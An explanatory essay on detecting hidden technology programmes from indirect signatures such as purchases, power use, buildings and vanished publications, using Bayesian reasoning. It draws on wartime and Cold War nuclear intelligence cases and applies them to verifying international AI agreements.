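# Inferring hidden technology programmes from indirect signatures

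## What hidden programmes leave visible

A hidden programme is a technical effort whose owner, usually a government or a company, conceals its existence, size, progress or results from rivals. The atomic bomb projects of the 1940s are the classic examples. Concealment is rarely complete, because a large technical effort needs materials, electricity, floor space and trained people, and outsiders may notice its owner acquiring them. A signature is an observable trace that a programme leaves whether or not its owner wants it to. Intelligence agencies have long used such traces, and so does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and looks for undeclared ones. Since about 2023, a few researchers have asked whether similar methods could expose hidden work on artificial intelligence.

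### Six kinds of signature

Signatures fall into six kinds: inputs bought, energy used, buildings, waste and emissions, people and publications, and results seen in the world.

Purchases are often the first visible sign of a hidden programme, since it needs equipment before it can do much. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes searching customs records for a surge of AI chips into a region, far beyond what its known facilities need. Data centres also need many other specialised parts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests looking at the suppliers' public statements and private paperwork. Such purchases can be ambiguous evidence, because many of the goods are "dual-use", the term that the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* uses for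 goods that also have legitimate applications.

Enriching uranium and running thousands of AI chips both take a lot of electricity around the clock. Most commercial buildings use less at night than by day, so a high, flat load stands out in a utility's records. However, many other facilities have similar loads. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists smelters, paper mills, chip factories and chemical plants among the other steady users, and cites an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with capacities of up to 500 megawatts each.

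Large buildings are hard to hide from satellites. Cleared land, new roofs, cooling units and electrical substations appear in commercial images, and a series of dated images shows how fast construction is progressing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group uses such images to catalogue AI data centres.

Waste and emissions are most useful for detecting nuclear work. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. American analysts learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949 from its fallout. The Office of Technology Assessment later concluded that sampling the environment for characteristic substances can greatly improve the detection of undeclared activity at known sites and significantly raise the chances of finding unknown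 ones. AI has no equivalent, because an AI data centre gives off the same heat and diesel exhaust from backup generators as an ordinary data centre.

Programmes also need specialists, who move house, change employers and sometimes stop publishing, as American physicists working on nuclear fission did after 1940. Some specialists also talk about their work. Finally, a programme may produce something outsiders can observe, such as an explosion, a missile flight, a product on sale or a break-in to a computer network that no known tool could have managed.

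Owners can try to counter each method of detection. Wasil and colleagues mention buying through shell companies, placing a data centre inside a power plant, releasing its heat into a large body of water, and keeping the staff small. Each disguise is expensive or slows the programme, and each hides only part of it. A shell company, for example, hides the buyer but not the building's roof.

### Four questions

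An observer may want to learn four things about a programme: its *existence*, its *size* (how many people, machines or megawatts it has), its *stage* (how far it has got, from research through construction to operation), and its *capability* (what its product can do). People easily infer one from another, most often capability from size, but the evidence seldom supports the inference.

Fallout from a nuclear test shows that a bomb exists and has exploded, but not how many more its owner can make in a year. Satellite images of a data centre, by contrast, reveal more about capacity than about what has been made there. Epoch AI can often estimate a site's power capacity from its cooling equipment, but it acknowledges that even a perfect analysis may not identify the user, because AI developers rent capacity from other companies, often under secret arrangements. Without knowing who the user is,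 an observer cannot tell from the building what they have made in it.

The stage a programme has reached also needs its own evidence. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) discusses the IAEA's in-house encyclopaedia of nuclear processes and their indicators. One such indicator is a filament-winding machine, which makes parts for the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium. An inspector would not find one in use in a working enrichment plant, so its purchase points to a programme that is still equipping itself. Reed and Feldman complain that the encyclopaedia concentrates on plants running at industrial scale, which makes it less helpful for spotting research or construction.

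As a rough guide:

| Kind of signature | Bears most on | Usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs bought | Size, early stages | Final use of the goods |
| Energy used | Size, whether a plant is running | What the plant does |
| Buildings | Size, progress of construction | User and purpose |
| Waste and emissions | Existence, and stage in nuclear work | Quality of the product |
| People and publications | Existence, sometimes very early | Size and capability |
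| Results in the world | Existence and capability | Size, and what else the owner has |

### Weighing a sign

Almost any single signature has an innocent explanation, so the practical problem is how far it should move an observer's opinion. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and its most convenient form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that a programme exists are the odds before the new evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the programme exists divided by its probability if it does not. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the odds of war double. Evidence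 that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even if it looks dramatic.

In an invented example, a country has 505 factories large and remote enough to look suspicious, and five of them conceal parts of a weapons programme. The prior odds for any one factory are 5 to 500, or 1 to 100. The programme uses a costly type of vacuum pump, and four of the five weapons factories have bought such pumps. So have 20 of the 500 ordinary factories, which use them to freeze-dry food or coat lenses. The likelihood ratio is 80 per cent divided by 4 per cent, which is 20. An analyst who learns that a particular factory has bought the pumps multiplies 1 to 100 by 20 and gets odds of 1 to 5, a probability of one in six. The factory is still probably ordinary, even though the purchase is twenty times as common among weapons factories. Counting gives the same result, since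 24 factories bought pumps and four of those belong to the programme.

The answer is low because only five of the 505 cases that look suspicious are real programmes. People tend to leave this proportion, the base rate, out of their estimates. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes a pilot who identifies an attacking fighter as Cambodian and makes such identifications correctly 80 per cent of the time. Because 85 per cent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese, the chance that this one was Cambodian is only 41 per cent.

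If the analyst treats pump purchases as proof, the 20 innocent buyers become false alarms, wrongly identified as hidden programmes, and the hidden plant that bought no pumps becomes a miss, a real programme that goes undetected. Demanding more evidence before raising the alarm reduces false alarms but adds misses, and no threshold eliminates both. A missing sign is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. One in five hidden plants bought no pumps, compared with 96 in 100 ordinary factories, so the odds that a factory without pumps is a hidden plant fall from 1:100 to 1:480. This is reassuring, but it would be more so if the programme could not do without pumps.

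The IAEA's encyclopaedia contains a crude version of these ratios, rating each indicator strong, medium or weak according to how specific the item is to one nuclear process. Reed and Feldman want it to record separately how *necessary* the item is. Centrifuge builders can make rotors from maraging steel, a very strong alloy, or from carbon fibre, so not finding maraging steel rules out very little. In Bayesian terms, an indicator causes few false alarms if the item seldom turns up without the programme, and few misses if the programme cannot do without the item.

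Suppose the analyst then finds another sign at the factory with the pumps. If it is also twenty times as common at hidden plants and unconnected with the pumps, the odds of 1 to 5 become 4 to 1, and the factory is probably part of the programme. If the new sign is a standing order for pump oil, the odds stay at 1 to 5, because everyone who owns the pumps buys the oil. Two signs with a common cause count for less than two independent ones, and sometimes for no more than one. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick recommends merging items so closely related that judging them separately would amount to double counting. Successive photographs of one construction site then count as one piece of evidence, as do several reports of one event. A large number of reports proves little by itself. By 1962 agents and refugees had made more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had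 confirmed none of them.

A subtler form of the problem arises as evidence accumulates. "No programme" covers several innocent explanations, and earlier evidence may have ruled out all but one. Once analysts know that a country is building a large civil nuclear industry, another order of reactor-grade graphite is about as likely with a bomb programme as without one, so its likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

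The weakest part of this reasoning is the prior, because nobody has counted the real hidden plants as somebody had in the invented case. When the CIA reviewed the evidence on Cuba in 1967, its analysts simply assumed starting odds of ten to one against Soviet missiles, and Zlotnick found that there were too few separate items of evidence to outweigh that choice reliably. He thought that perhaps the best an analyst could do was to state how far the evidence had shifted the odds. That seems right for hidden programmes generally, because two people who disagree about the starting odds can still agree that a discovery multiplies them by five.

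### Models, chips and megawatts

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on huge amounts of text and other data. Training produces a set of files. Inference is running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a leading model takes weeks or months of concentrated computing, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. An unreleased model is one its developer has trained and may use internally but has not offered to the public.

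Training and running AI models both take compute, or processing capacity. Most of the arithmetic can happen in parallel, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines AI chips by their efficiency at parallel arithmetic. IFP, an American think tank, says that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on an iPhone 12 would take more than 60,000 years. Developers instead use data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and fast connections to tens of thousands of chips or more.

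AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022. Epoch AI adds up the rated speeds of all the chips at a site, in eight-bit operations per second, and divides the total by the H100's rating of about two thousand trillion.

The size of a data centre is usually given in megawatts, which can refer to IT power, total facility power or average consumption. IT power is the electricity the site can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. Across the sites that Epoch AI covers, total facility power is 20 to 50 per cent higher than IT power, while average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per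 cent of capacity. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power may therefore have 120 to 150 megawatts of facility power and draw 72 to 120 megawatts on average, so an estimate of its computing capacity based on metered electricity use could be too high or too low. At the top end, a 1,000-megawatt site draws about as much power as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

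Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that yields the same AI capability from less compute. It makes a developer's AI capability harder to infer from measurable signs such as a site's power use. If a developer privately finds a method that needs a quarter of the usual compute, a 100-megawatt site can do work that outsiders would expect to require 400 megawatts.

### What an AI lead could consist of

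Calling a company or country "ahead" in AI can mean that it has more compute, better methods or a better model. The three often go together, since compute and methods produce models, but hiding each one would pose very different problems.

A lead in compute is the most physical kind of lead, because someone has to make, ship, house and cool the chips. The first three kinds of signature therefore all apply, and they are mainly evidence of its size. The owner's best chance of hiding it is to disguise the site as something ordinary or spread the chips across many small sites.

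Better methods can consist of a few people's knowledge and a modest amount of code, and they require no unusual purchases or new buildings. Outsiders might notice that certain researchers have gone quiet or changed jobs, or that a product is better or cheaper than its maker's compute would explain, though by then the method is already in use. Better methods also make physical evidence harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, and smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary ones. A 12-metre container can hold 100 H100-equivalents with no distinctive equipment outside.

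A better AI model may leave the fewest visible traces, at least at first. Its developer can train it in a known data centre, on chips that analysts have already counted, and then keep its files private. The building looks the same from orbit after training ends as it did before. Outsiders then have to rely on people who have seen the model and on things the model has done.

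## Missing fission papers and the whereabouts of physicists, 1940 to 1945

Before the Second World War, physicists signed and dated their papers, named the institutes where they had done the experiments, and taught courses that their universities announced in advance. During the war, observers in two countries used what was left of this public record to judge whether a rival was building an atomic bomb. In the Soviet Union, Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing abroad and concluded that other countries were secretly working on a bomb. In Britain, Rudolf Peierls and others noticed that most German physicists were still at their usual posts, which suggested that Germany was not making an all-out effort to build one.

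### How American physicists stopped publishing

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, usually after a neutron hits it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938. If the splitting nuclei release enough new neutrons to split others, the process spreads as a chain reaction, which causes an explosion if it is fast enough. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although nuclear physicists mostly thought that the next generation would have to deal with it.

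In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart traces the campaign by Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, to keep dangerous results away from Germany. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that they might have to keep some findings out of print. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered a similar suggestion with "Nuts!" By mid-March both the Paris and the Columbia groups had shown that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, but asked its editor to hold them. A group in Washington and two prominent British physicists promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that the findings could be kept secret but went along with the plan.

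Joliot refused. His team feared that others would publish first, that they would then lose funding for nuclear power, and that papers circulating privately in four countries would reach Germany anyway. They had also seen an American news release that wrongly implied the Washington group had already announced their discovery. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research.

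When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of possible military interest. The United States was neutral, and American papers kept appearing for another nine months. Szilard tried to stop them one at a time. He held back his own long paper of February 1940, which concluded that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi then found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping this secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the group, asked him to. In late May, Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor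 would turn ordinary uranium into a new element capable of fission. This element was plutonium, which was later used as the explosive in the Nagasaki bomb.

On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* did publish a closely related letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step on Turner's route to plutonium, though they had not seen the connection. Physicists as far away as Britain protested its publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had recently become chairman of a small committee on uranium publications, and on his own initiative he was asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated each paper by post, released the ones it thought harmless, and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Weart writes that within a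 few weeks the committee had complete control of what Americans published on the subject.

The US government took no part in withholding fission papers. When Szilard raised the matter with its uranium committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists might like to censor themselves. The American silence began well before there was an American bomb programme. According to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, President Roosevelt told his adviser Vannevar Bush to go ahead and explore a bomb only in October 1941 (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

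The censors did keep a valuable figure from Germany, the rate at which carbon absorbs neutrons. German experimenters wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many to work as a moderator, and the German project turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Birmingham, had earlier published a way to calculate critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. He later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Holloway says that two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, used his method to work out that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material.

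### Flerov's inference

Flerov was a young physicist in Leningrad who worked under Igor Kurchatov, later the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project. In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak were studying uranium with an ionisation chamber, which registers the electrical pulse from each fission. When they took the neutron source away, the chamber kept registering fissions. Kurchatov insisted on a control experiment, so they repeated the measurement at night in a Moscow metro station, where the ground overhead would block cosmic rays (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). The fissions continued because uranium nuclei occasionally split with nothing hitting them, a process called spontaneous fission.

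The two published a short report on spontaneous fission in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and no American answered it in print. Igor Golovin, Kurchatov's biographer, later took the lack of a response as a sign of a secret American project, according to a remark quoted second-hand by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books. This was weak evidence by itself, since many sound papers draw no published reply for a year or two, and spontaneous fission is so rare that few laboratories could have checked the result quickly.

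After Germany invaded in June 1941, Soviet fission research stopped and Flerov went into the air force to train as an engineer. He was already pressing for the research to resume, and got leave to argue for it at a seminar in Kazan, where the institute's main staff had moved. Early in 1942 he managed to look through foreign physics journals and found nothing new on fission. Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, repeats Holloway's account that this made Flerov "even more determined". Flerov was convinced before he had this evidence, which is a reason to examine the evidence with some care.

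His reasoning, as Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, and an encyclopaedia entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, describe it, went roughly as follows:

1. Before the war, foreign laboratories published regularly on the fission of uranium.
2. The recent journals contained no new results on it.
3. This could not be a coincidence, so physicists abroad must be keeping their results secret.
4. They would do so only if the work had military value, and its obvious military use was a bomb.
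5. The United States, Britain and Germany were therefore developing a bomb, and the Soviet Union, having stopped, was falling behind.

Steps 2 and 3 must be tested against more ordinary explanations. Lost post is easy to rule out, because it would have removed whole issues of a journal, whereas Flerov had issues from which one subject had disappeared. He could have checked the issue numbers for gaps.

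Lack of interest is also an unlikely explanation. Fission had been discovered barely three years earlier, and many questions were still open, including several about a possible new source of power. Even when a subject disappoints researchers, negative results and reviews continue to appear for a while, and the researchers soon publish on other subjects. It would be odd for physicists in three countries to abandon fission at the same time without comment.

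War work is a much better innocent explanation. Britain and Germany had been at war since 1939, and their physicists had plenty of other work to do. The explanation fits the United States less well, because it entered the war only in December 1941 and most of the American journal issues that could have reached a Soviet reader by early 1942 dated from peacetime. Even so, many American nuclear physicists began leaving for radar research in late 1940.

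Other war work could be mistaken for a bomb project, as the Soviet case shows. Kurchatov had gone to protect warships from magnetic mines, and other nuclear physicists had joined the army. Zeldovich and Khariton had sent the second part of a review of fission to a Soviet journal in 1941, but it did not appear until 1983. A foreigner who applied Flerov's five steps to Soviet journals in early 1942 would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had a bomb project, several months before Stalin ordered even a feasibility study.

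The inference is weakest between steps 3 and 5, because physicists may stop publishing as a precaution before anyone has decided to build anything, as Breit's committee had done. The missing papers had a high likelihood ratio for secrecy over openness, but a ratio close to 1 for a bomb programme over caution, since either would keep fission papers out of the journals. The lack of replies to Flerov's paper added little evidence, because censorship would explain that too.

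If Flerov had found the same gap in the autumn of 1940, he would presumably have drawn the same conclusion and been wrong about the United States. He was right by April 1942, the date Peierls gives for Flerov's letter to Stalin. The British government had decided in the late summer of 1941 to make a bomb, and Roosevelt had given his approval that October. Flerov was half right about Germany, which was doing secret research on fission but whose leaders decided during the war, in effect, not to go ahead with a bomb.

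How persuasive the gap seemed also depended on what a reader already believed. Flerov's calculations had convinced him that a bomb was feasible. According to Shamberg, Stalin thought such a powerful bomb was impossible and took the first intelligence reports about one as disinformation meant to divert Soviet resources from the war.

### What the letters changed

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, Flerov's 1942 letter to Kurchatov contained pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental "gun"-type bomb, which shoots one piece of nuclear material into another. Kurchatov did not reply, so Flerov wrote to Stalin, asking for a meeting on nuclear research and warning that once the West had a bomb there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work in the Soviet Union. He also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defence Committee's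 representative for science, arguing that the first country to build a bomb could dictate its terms to the world.

The argument from missing papers has become the famous part of the story, and people have embellished it. The Linda Hall Library, for example, says Flerov searched *Physical Review Letters*, a journal founded in 1958, and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. But McMillan and Abelson's letter was then less than two years old. More careful accounts also disagree about when the papers stopped. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the USSR's atomic project"), say mid-1940, Kovalchuk and colleagues say the end of that year, and Shamberg says autumn 1941. They may disagree partly because Breit's committee released papers it considered harmless, which would have made publication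 end gradually.

Accounts also differ on when Flerov was released from the army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913") places his release in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Dyakov and Gurevich cite institutional records showing that a government commission approved his recall on 5 June 1942 and that his old institute took him back from 20 August.

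It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him. Dyakov and Gurevich add that nobody has established what became of the originals that Flerov sent to the government. One of his letters did reach Kaftanov, who knew what fission was and had visited Hahn's laboratory in Berlin before the German invasion.

By then Moscow had much better evidence. In September 1941 a Soviet agent in London reported on a British meeting about a uranium bomb. In October another agent supplied the report of the MAUD committee, which had studied the question for the British government. According to Holloway's summary, the committee thought a bomb could be built within two or three years, using about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Soviet officials did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that information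 this good was a trap. But by 10 March 1942 his staff had prepared a letter to Stalin that described the British work and recommended coordinating Soviet research.

Like Flerov, Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific and technical espionage for the Soviet secret police, noticed that Western articles on uranium had stopped and concluded that the subject was secret because of its military importance. According to Shamberg, he asked his officers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany to find out where the research was going on. Flerov, a lieutenant with access to some journals, could do little with the inference except write letters, but Kvasnikov could use it to decide what his agents should look for, which is probably the best use for evidence of this kind.

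Historians differ over how much Flerov's letter mattered. Shamberg judges that it "did not play a decisive role" and was simply added to the numerous reports from agents. Peierls doubted that it would have made a difference by itself. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's new interest in its physicists to the secret reports from abroad. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a journal review of Holloway's book, credits Beria with first alerting Stalin, in early 1942. Kovalchuk and colleagues, who work at the institute named after Kurchatov, give more of the credit to scientists and treat intelligence as support for the scientists' case. Some popular Russian accounts still call Flerov's letter decisive.

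The sequence of events suggests that Flerov had a modest influence. In the spring of 1942 Kaftanov and the physicist Abram Ioffe proposed a research centre for nuclear weapons to the State Defence Committee. Ioffe then drafted the order that Stalin signed on 28 September, which required the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. Flerov may well have helped to persuade Kaftanov. His evidence was also harder to plant than the MAUD report. British intelligence could forge a document to mislead Beria, but it could hardly have stopped physicists in three countries, including Germany, from publishing. It is unclear whether anyone in Moscow used the journals to check the spies' reports.

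Neither the open nor the secret evidence led to a large Soviet programme during the war. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. In a letter to Beria, Kurchatov (1944) described an unprecedented concentration of scientists and engineers abroad and said the situation at home remained "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

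### The watch on German physicists

Britain and the United States feared a German bomb. Refugee physicists knew how strong German physics was, and some of their early evidence was about who was working where. In his 1939 letter to Roosevelt, Albert Einstein mentioned that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry, was working with chemists on uranium at one of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes, Germany's leading research centres. Einstein repeated the point in a 1940 letter, which *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) reprints. This was good evidence of German interest in uranium, but it did not show how many people Weizsäcker was working with.

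Peierls and others looked for evidence of how many physicists were working on the German fission project. During the war, German universities still announced their lecture courses with the lecturers' names, and German journals still printed papers with the authors' institutes. Peierls had trained in Germany and had worked under Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist on the project, so he knew who mattered in German physics and roughly where each of them ought to be. He could therefore search the lists and journals for physicists who were missing or had moved without an obvious reason. Most of the physicists appeared to be in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects.

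Nuclear physicists were scarce, so a country with a crash programme would take them away from teaching and put them to work together. The Americans did so from 1943 at Los Alamos, after J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed gathering them in one laboratory under one direction. A German reading American course lists that year would have found many of the best-known names missing. Full German course lists were therefore much more likely if Germany had no crash programme than if it had one.

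University course lists were much less useful for detecting a small programme, because a professor could lecture on optics in the morning and work on a reactor in the afternoon. This was close to what happened in Germany. The army had taken over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, but it also planned to spread the work over 22 institutes, whose staff did not have to move far. Holloway has seen an estimate of about 1,000 people on the whole project, most of whom would have made no difference to a list of courses.

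Heisenberg's travels were similarly hard to interpret. *From the Discovery of Nuclear Fission to the Atomic Bomb*, a set of course notes, lists his wartime lectures in Copenhagen, Budapest, Zürich, the occupied Netherlands and Kraków. Each trip needed several official approvals and a report afterwards. A government that believed he was about to give it a decisive weapon would have taken a strange risk by sending him to neutral Switzerland. But he was running secret uranium research throughout, and the trips did not reveal it.

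Fear of a German bomb therefore persisted despite the reassuring signs. Germany had a head start in nuclear physics, the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia, more than 1,000 tons of uranium concentrate in occupied Belgium, and a heavy-water plant in Norway. The Allies also knew from the MAUD report that a bomb was feasible, and had no reason to suppose Heisenberg had missed what Peierls had seen. A lecture list could be out of date, and a university could print the name of a man who had left. A false alarm would waste some effort, but missing a real programme could lose the war, so even odds of twenty to one against a German bomb would not have justified relaxing.

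Only evidence from inside the German project could settle the matter. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far Germany had got. The Americans chose the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as its scientific leader for his personal connections, his knowledge of atomic physics and his languages, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had held a professorship, and seized the papers he had left behind. Goudsmit concluded from the letters and notes among them that the Germans had not achieved a chain reaction and had no bomb in prospect.

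Some people took longer to stop worrying. When Heisenberg lectured in Zürich in December 1944, the audience included Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher working as an American intelligence agent. Berg had orders to kill Heisenberg if he appeared to be succeeding with a bomb, but did not shoot him.

The Strasbourg papers confirmed what the lecture lists had suggested about the size of the German effort. They also showed how little progress the project had made, which no list could have shown. Holloway reports that in 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb. Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious.

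### Existence and size, but not stage or capability

The journals were better evidence that a programme existed, while the lecture lists were better evidence of its size. A gap in publication can appear before a programme has any buildings or large purchases, which is why Flerov could notice something from a desk in wartime Russia. However, the gap doesn't show how large the programme is. Breit's committee kept sensitive fission papers out of the American journals with little more than letters. The same ambiguity arises when an AI company stops publishing, since it may only be guarding trade secrets. Peierls's method could put a rough upper limit on the German effort, but it could not have shown that there was none.

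The two kinds of evidence are more informative together, as four wartime cases show:

| Case | Fission papers | Nuclear physicists | Actual programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, summer 1940 | Largely withheld | Mostly at their universities | Small-scale research, no bomb programme |
| United States, 1943–44 | Withheld | Many gone to secret laboratories | All-out bomb programme |
| Germany, 1942–44 | Largely withheld | Mostly at their usual posts | Research by about 1,000 people |
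| Soviet Union, early 1942 | Stopped | Evacuated, in the army or on other war work | None |

Missing papers suggest caution or a modest project if the physicists are still in place. An observer who knew both facts about the United States in 1940 would have had no reason to infer a bomb factory. If the physicists have also left their posts, the observer still has to learn where they went. The Soviet Union in early 1942 and the United States in 1943 would have looked much alike from their journals and lecture lists, although only the United States was building a bomb.

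Neither method revealed much about how far a programme had progressed. The date when papers disappear shows roughly when somebody began to think the subject dangerous, which in the American case was more than a year before the government decided to pursue a bomb. Peierls could argue that a project without many people was unlikely to be far along, but only because the Allies knew from their own work how large an effort a bomb required. If the Germans had found a method that needed far fewer people, their full lecture lists would have been falsely reassuring.

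The open record contained almost nothing about capability, and the Soviet Union learned about that from documents. When Kurchatov read the MAUD report in late 1942, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. German physicists had no such report, though they worried that the Americans would get a bomb first. Plokhy writes in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* that nobody in Germany became more concerned about this than Heisenberg. In August 1945 he and nine colleagues were prisoners at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence had hidden microphones. When the BBC announced at six o'clock that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, Heisenberg did not believe it. He accepted it after the nine o'clock news, but was still unsure how much uranium such a bomb would need.

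## Calcium orders and power lines in the Soviet uranium programme

American analysts had little doubt that the crash programme Stalin ordered after Hiroshima existed, but they needed to know its size and when it would succeed. They could not visit the sites. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game* (Bukharin, 2004) counts ten closed cities that housed nuclear facilities and did not appear on Soviet maps. The analysts therefore studied what the programme bought and, later, how much electricity it used. Henry Lowenhaupt, who moved from the American wartime bomb project to the CIA, described both efforts in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*.

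### The orders at Bitterfeld

The plutonium reactors of the 1940s ran on natural uranium metal. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, so the chain reaction has few neutrons to spare. Traces of boron or cadmium can absorb enough of them to stop it. To make the metal, chemists heat uranium oxide or fluoride with calcium, which takes up the oxygen or fluorine. Impurities in the calcium can pass into the uranium, so makers of reactor metal have to distil the calcium first. Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron or cadmium.

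In December 1946 a chemical engineer told the Americans in Berlin, without being asked, that the former I. G. Farben works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had just begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. The engineer wrongly believed that calcium slowed neutrons. As Lowenhaupt recounts in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (1973), the analysts recognised that it was for making uranium because they had read reports on the Auergesellschaft, which had used calcium to make Germany's wartime uranium. They also knew that the company's uranium specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, and his team had gone to work for the Soviet Union.

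By mid-January 1947 they had confirmed the story and learned that the Soviets required 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. They then looked for innocent explanations. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of 95 per cent pure calcium, which manufacturers used to remove the last traces of gas from radio tubes, and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. The German navy and air force had bought a calcium compound to inflate balloons. American firms made only three to five tons of calcium metal a year for non-atomic purposes. British intelligence also surveyed ordinary uses itself, in case the order was a false trail.

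The purity of the calcium was stronger evidence than the quantity. German industry had used a comparable tonnage in cruder forms, so a large order for ordinary calcium might have been for Soviet railway bearings. No German customer had wanted 30 tons a month of distilled calcium. The order therefore had a very high likelihood ratio for uranium production.

The analysts took longer to establish where the calcium was going. Different reports named Zaporozhe, Leningrad, Magnitogorsk, Kiev and Dzerzhinsk, and the Soviet authorities kept changing the names and addresses on the paperwork. The best evidence pointed to Elektrostal, a steel town east of Moscow. A German scientist, Adolf Krebs, had been taken there for a job interview with Riehl and reported that Riehl was producing uranium. According to an older British report, carloads of Czechoslovak uranium ore were going to the same town. An agent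 at Bitterfeld then obtained documents showing that three railway wagons of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Lowenhaupt admits that the analysts may have been lucky in their choice of destination.

Late that year Frank Spedding, a leading American expert on uranium metal, analysed samples of the distilled calcium and found them good enough for the American programme. The British also had an agent inside the works who supplied monthly shipping figures, box by box.

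### From calcium to uranium

Freeing one atom of uranium from its dioxide or tetrafluoride takes two atoms of calcium, and a uranium atom weighs about six times as much as a calcium atom, so a ton of calcium can yield at most about three tons of uranium. Real plants yield less because they use extra calcium and lose some material. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967), gives a working figure of 60 tons of uranium from 30 tons of calcium, two-thirds of the theoretical yield. Union Carbide, which made calcium for the American programme, helped the CIA estimate the efficiencies in 1948.

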